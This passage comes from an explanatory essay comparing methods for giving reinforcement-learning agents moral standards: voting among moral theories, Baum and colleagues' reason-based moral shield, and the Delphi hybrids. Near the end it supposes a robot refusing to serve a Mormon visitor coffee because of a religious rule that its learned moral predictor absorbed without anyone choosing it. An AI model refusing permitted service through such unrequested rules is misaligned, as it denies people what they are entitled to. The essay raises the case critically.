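Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ is its Q-value for the action. μᵢ is its average Q-value for the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much its Q-values typically vary between actions. If the trolley choice is the only one the agent faces, diverting scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and doing nothing scores −0.2. These scores are the same whether the duty-based penalty is −1 or −10.

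Nash voting can miss a compromise that is acceptable under both theories. In variance voting, adding an option that is disastrous under one theory widens the spread of that theory's scores, which reduces its influence on the choice between the other options. This happens even if the agent would never choose the disastrous option.

Voting among moral theories preserves a disagreement that a majority label would hide, but someone still has to choose the theories and how much credence to give each. The reward functions also have to cover every situation the agent meets. A learned predictor for each theory could extend the method beyond trolley problems, but it would have to estimate how much is at stake under that theory. The ETHICS classifiers estimate only how likely people are to apply a label.

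### Reasons that defeat other reasons

Baum and colleagues object to converting morality into a number and adding it to the reward. Their moral shield instead uses the reasons the agent has learned and an order of priority among them.

Their example is an agent that has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, and an agent that walks into someone on the bridge pushes them off. The agent has two rules:

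- if a person is on the bridge, wait;
- if a person is drowning, rescue them.

The second rule has priority. If one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge in the agent's way, the agent can't follow both rules, so the duty to rescue overrides the duty to wait. The shield then permits only steps that are part of a rescue. In every other case, both rules apply.

Unlike a fixed penalty, the shield makes waiting a pro tanto duty, which only a more important moral reason can override, however many points the parcel is worth. The shield also identifies the reason behind each restriction. If two conflicting rules had no order of priority, the agent would choose between them at random. Baum and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to act in ways it can justify with good reasons, even where nobody knows which action is right.

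The method needs a lot of information, which the designer of the bridge world provides by labelling the morally relevant facts in each state and specifying which steps count as waiting or rescuing. In an open-ended environment, the agent would need a learned model to recognise that someone was drowning, and that model could fail in unfamiliar situations too. The agent's reasons also depend on the "moral judge" who corrects it, so the method replaces the opinion of a crowd with that of one person or program.

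The 2024 paper left testing for later. A follow-up by Dargasz (2025), *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a first working version and initial experiments. The experiments do not show whether an agent could learn a large set of reasons without contradictions.

### Combining principles with examples

Like Tennant and colleagues, the Delphi team (Jiang and colleagues) came to favour a mixture of explicit principles and learning. They start with examples of human judgement because abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because examples leave less room for the researchers' own values. But examples also pass on the prejudices of the people who supplied them, so the team wants principles of justice to correct the result.

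Delphi+, the first attempt to correct Delphi, added crowdworkers' answers to 78,131 queries that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about gender, race and other identities. It rejected 0.68% of human-rights statements, down from 1.30% for Delphi. But because crowdworkers still supplied the answers, human-rights principles influenced the training only through the researchers' choice of topics. That choice depends on the researchers' values, which learning from examples was supposed to keep out.

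A mixture also needs a rule for resolving conflicts between its parts. In the team's other hybrid, Delphi's verdicts can outweigh a written rule such as "do not kill". In Baum and colleagues' design, a moral rule always takes precedence over the task reward. When an agent has a strong incentive to do harm, the second design is safer for enforcing the few prohibitions that people can state clearly and widely accept. A learned predictor is more useful in the many situations they don't cover, where a small penalty limits the effect of its mistakes.

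### Objections to any moral standard

Several of these criticisms apply to every moral standard for machines. Someone has to choose the rules, weights, credences or priorities, and the people affected may disagree with the choice. A developer who writes the rules alone consults far fewer people than Delphi's team did. Written rules become outdated as morality changes, just as labels do. A machine can't take responsibility for what it does, so a person or company has to, whether the machine follows a rulebook or a predictor.

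The objection to treating common opinion as correct applies only to predictors of human judgement. Someone who writes a rule can defend it with reasons, but a predictor's score of 0.95 is only an estimate of how many people would agree.

Learned predictors can also pick up standards that nobody decided to include. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad" and outputs that Mormons should not drink coffee. The first judgement concerns health and the second religion. A robot that used these judgements as moral penalties could refuse to bring a Mormon visitor coffee, even though its developer never chose to enforce religious rules.

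A written rule is also easier to challenge. European data protection law lets people contest some automated decisions that affect them. The visitor could point to a written ban on serving coffee and dispute it, and the developer could delete it. If the refusal came from Delphi, it would be based on a pattern learned from 1.7 million judgements, and the developer might not know which of them to change. An LLM judge with a written standard in its prompt falls between the two, because people can read and dispute the standard but can't inspect how the model applies it.
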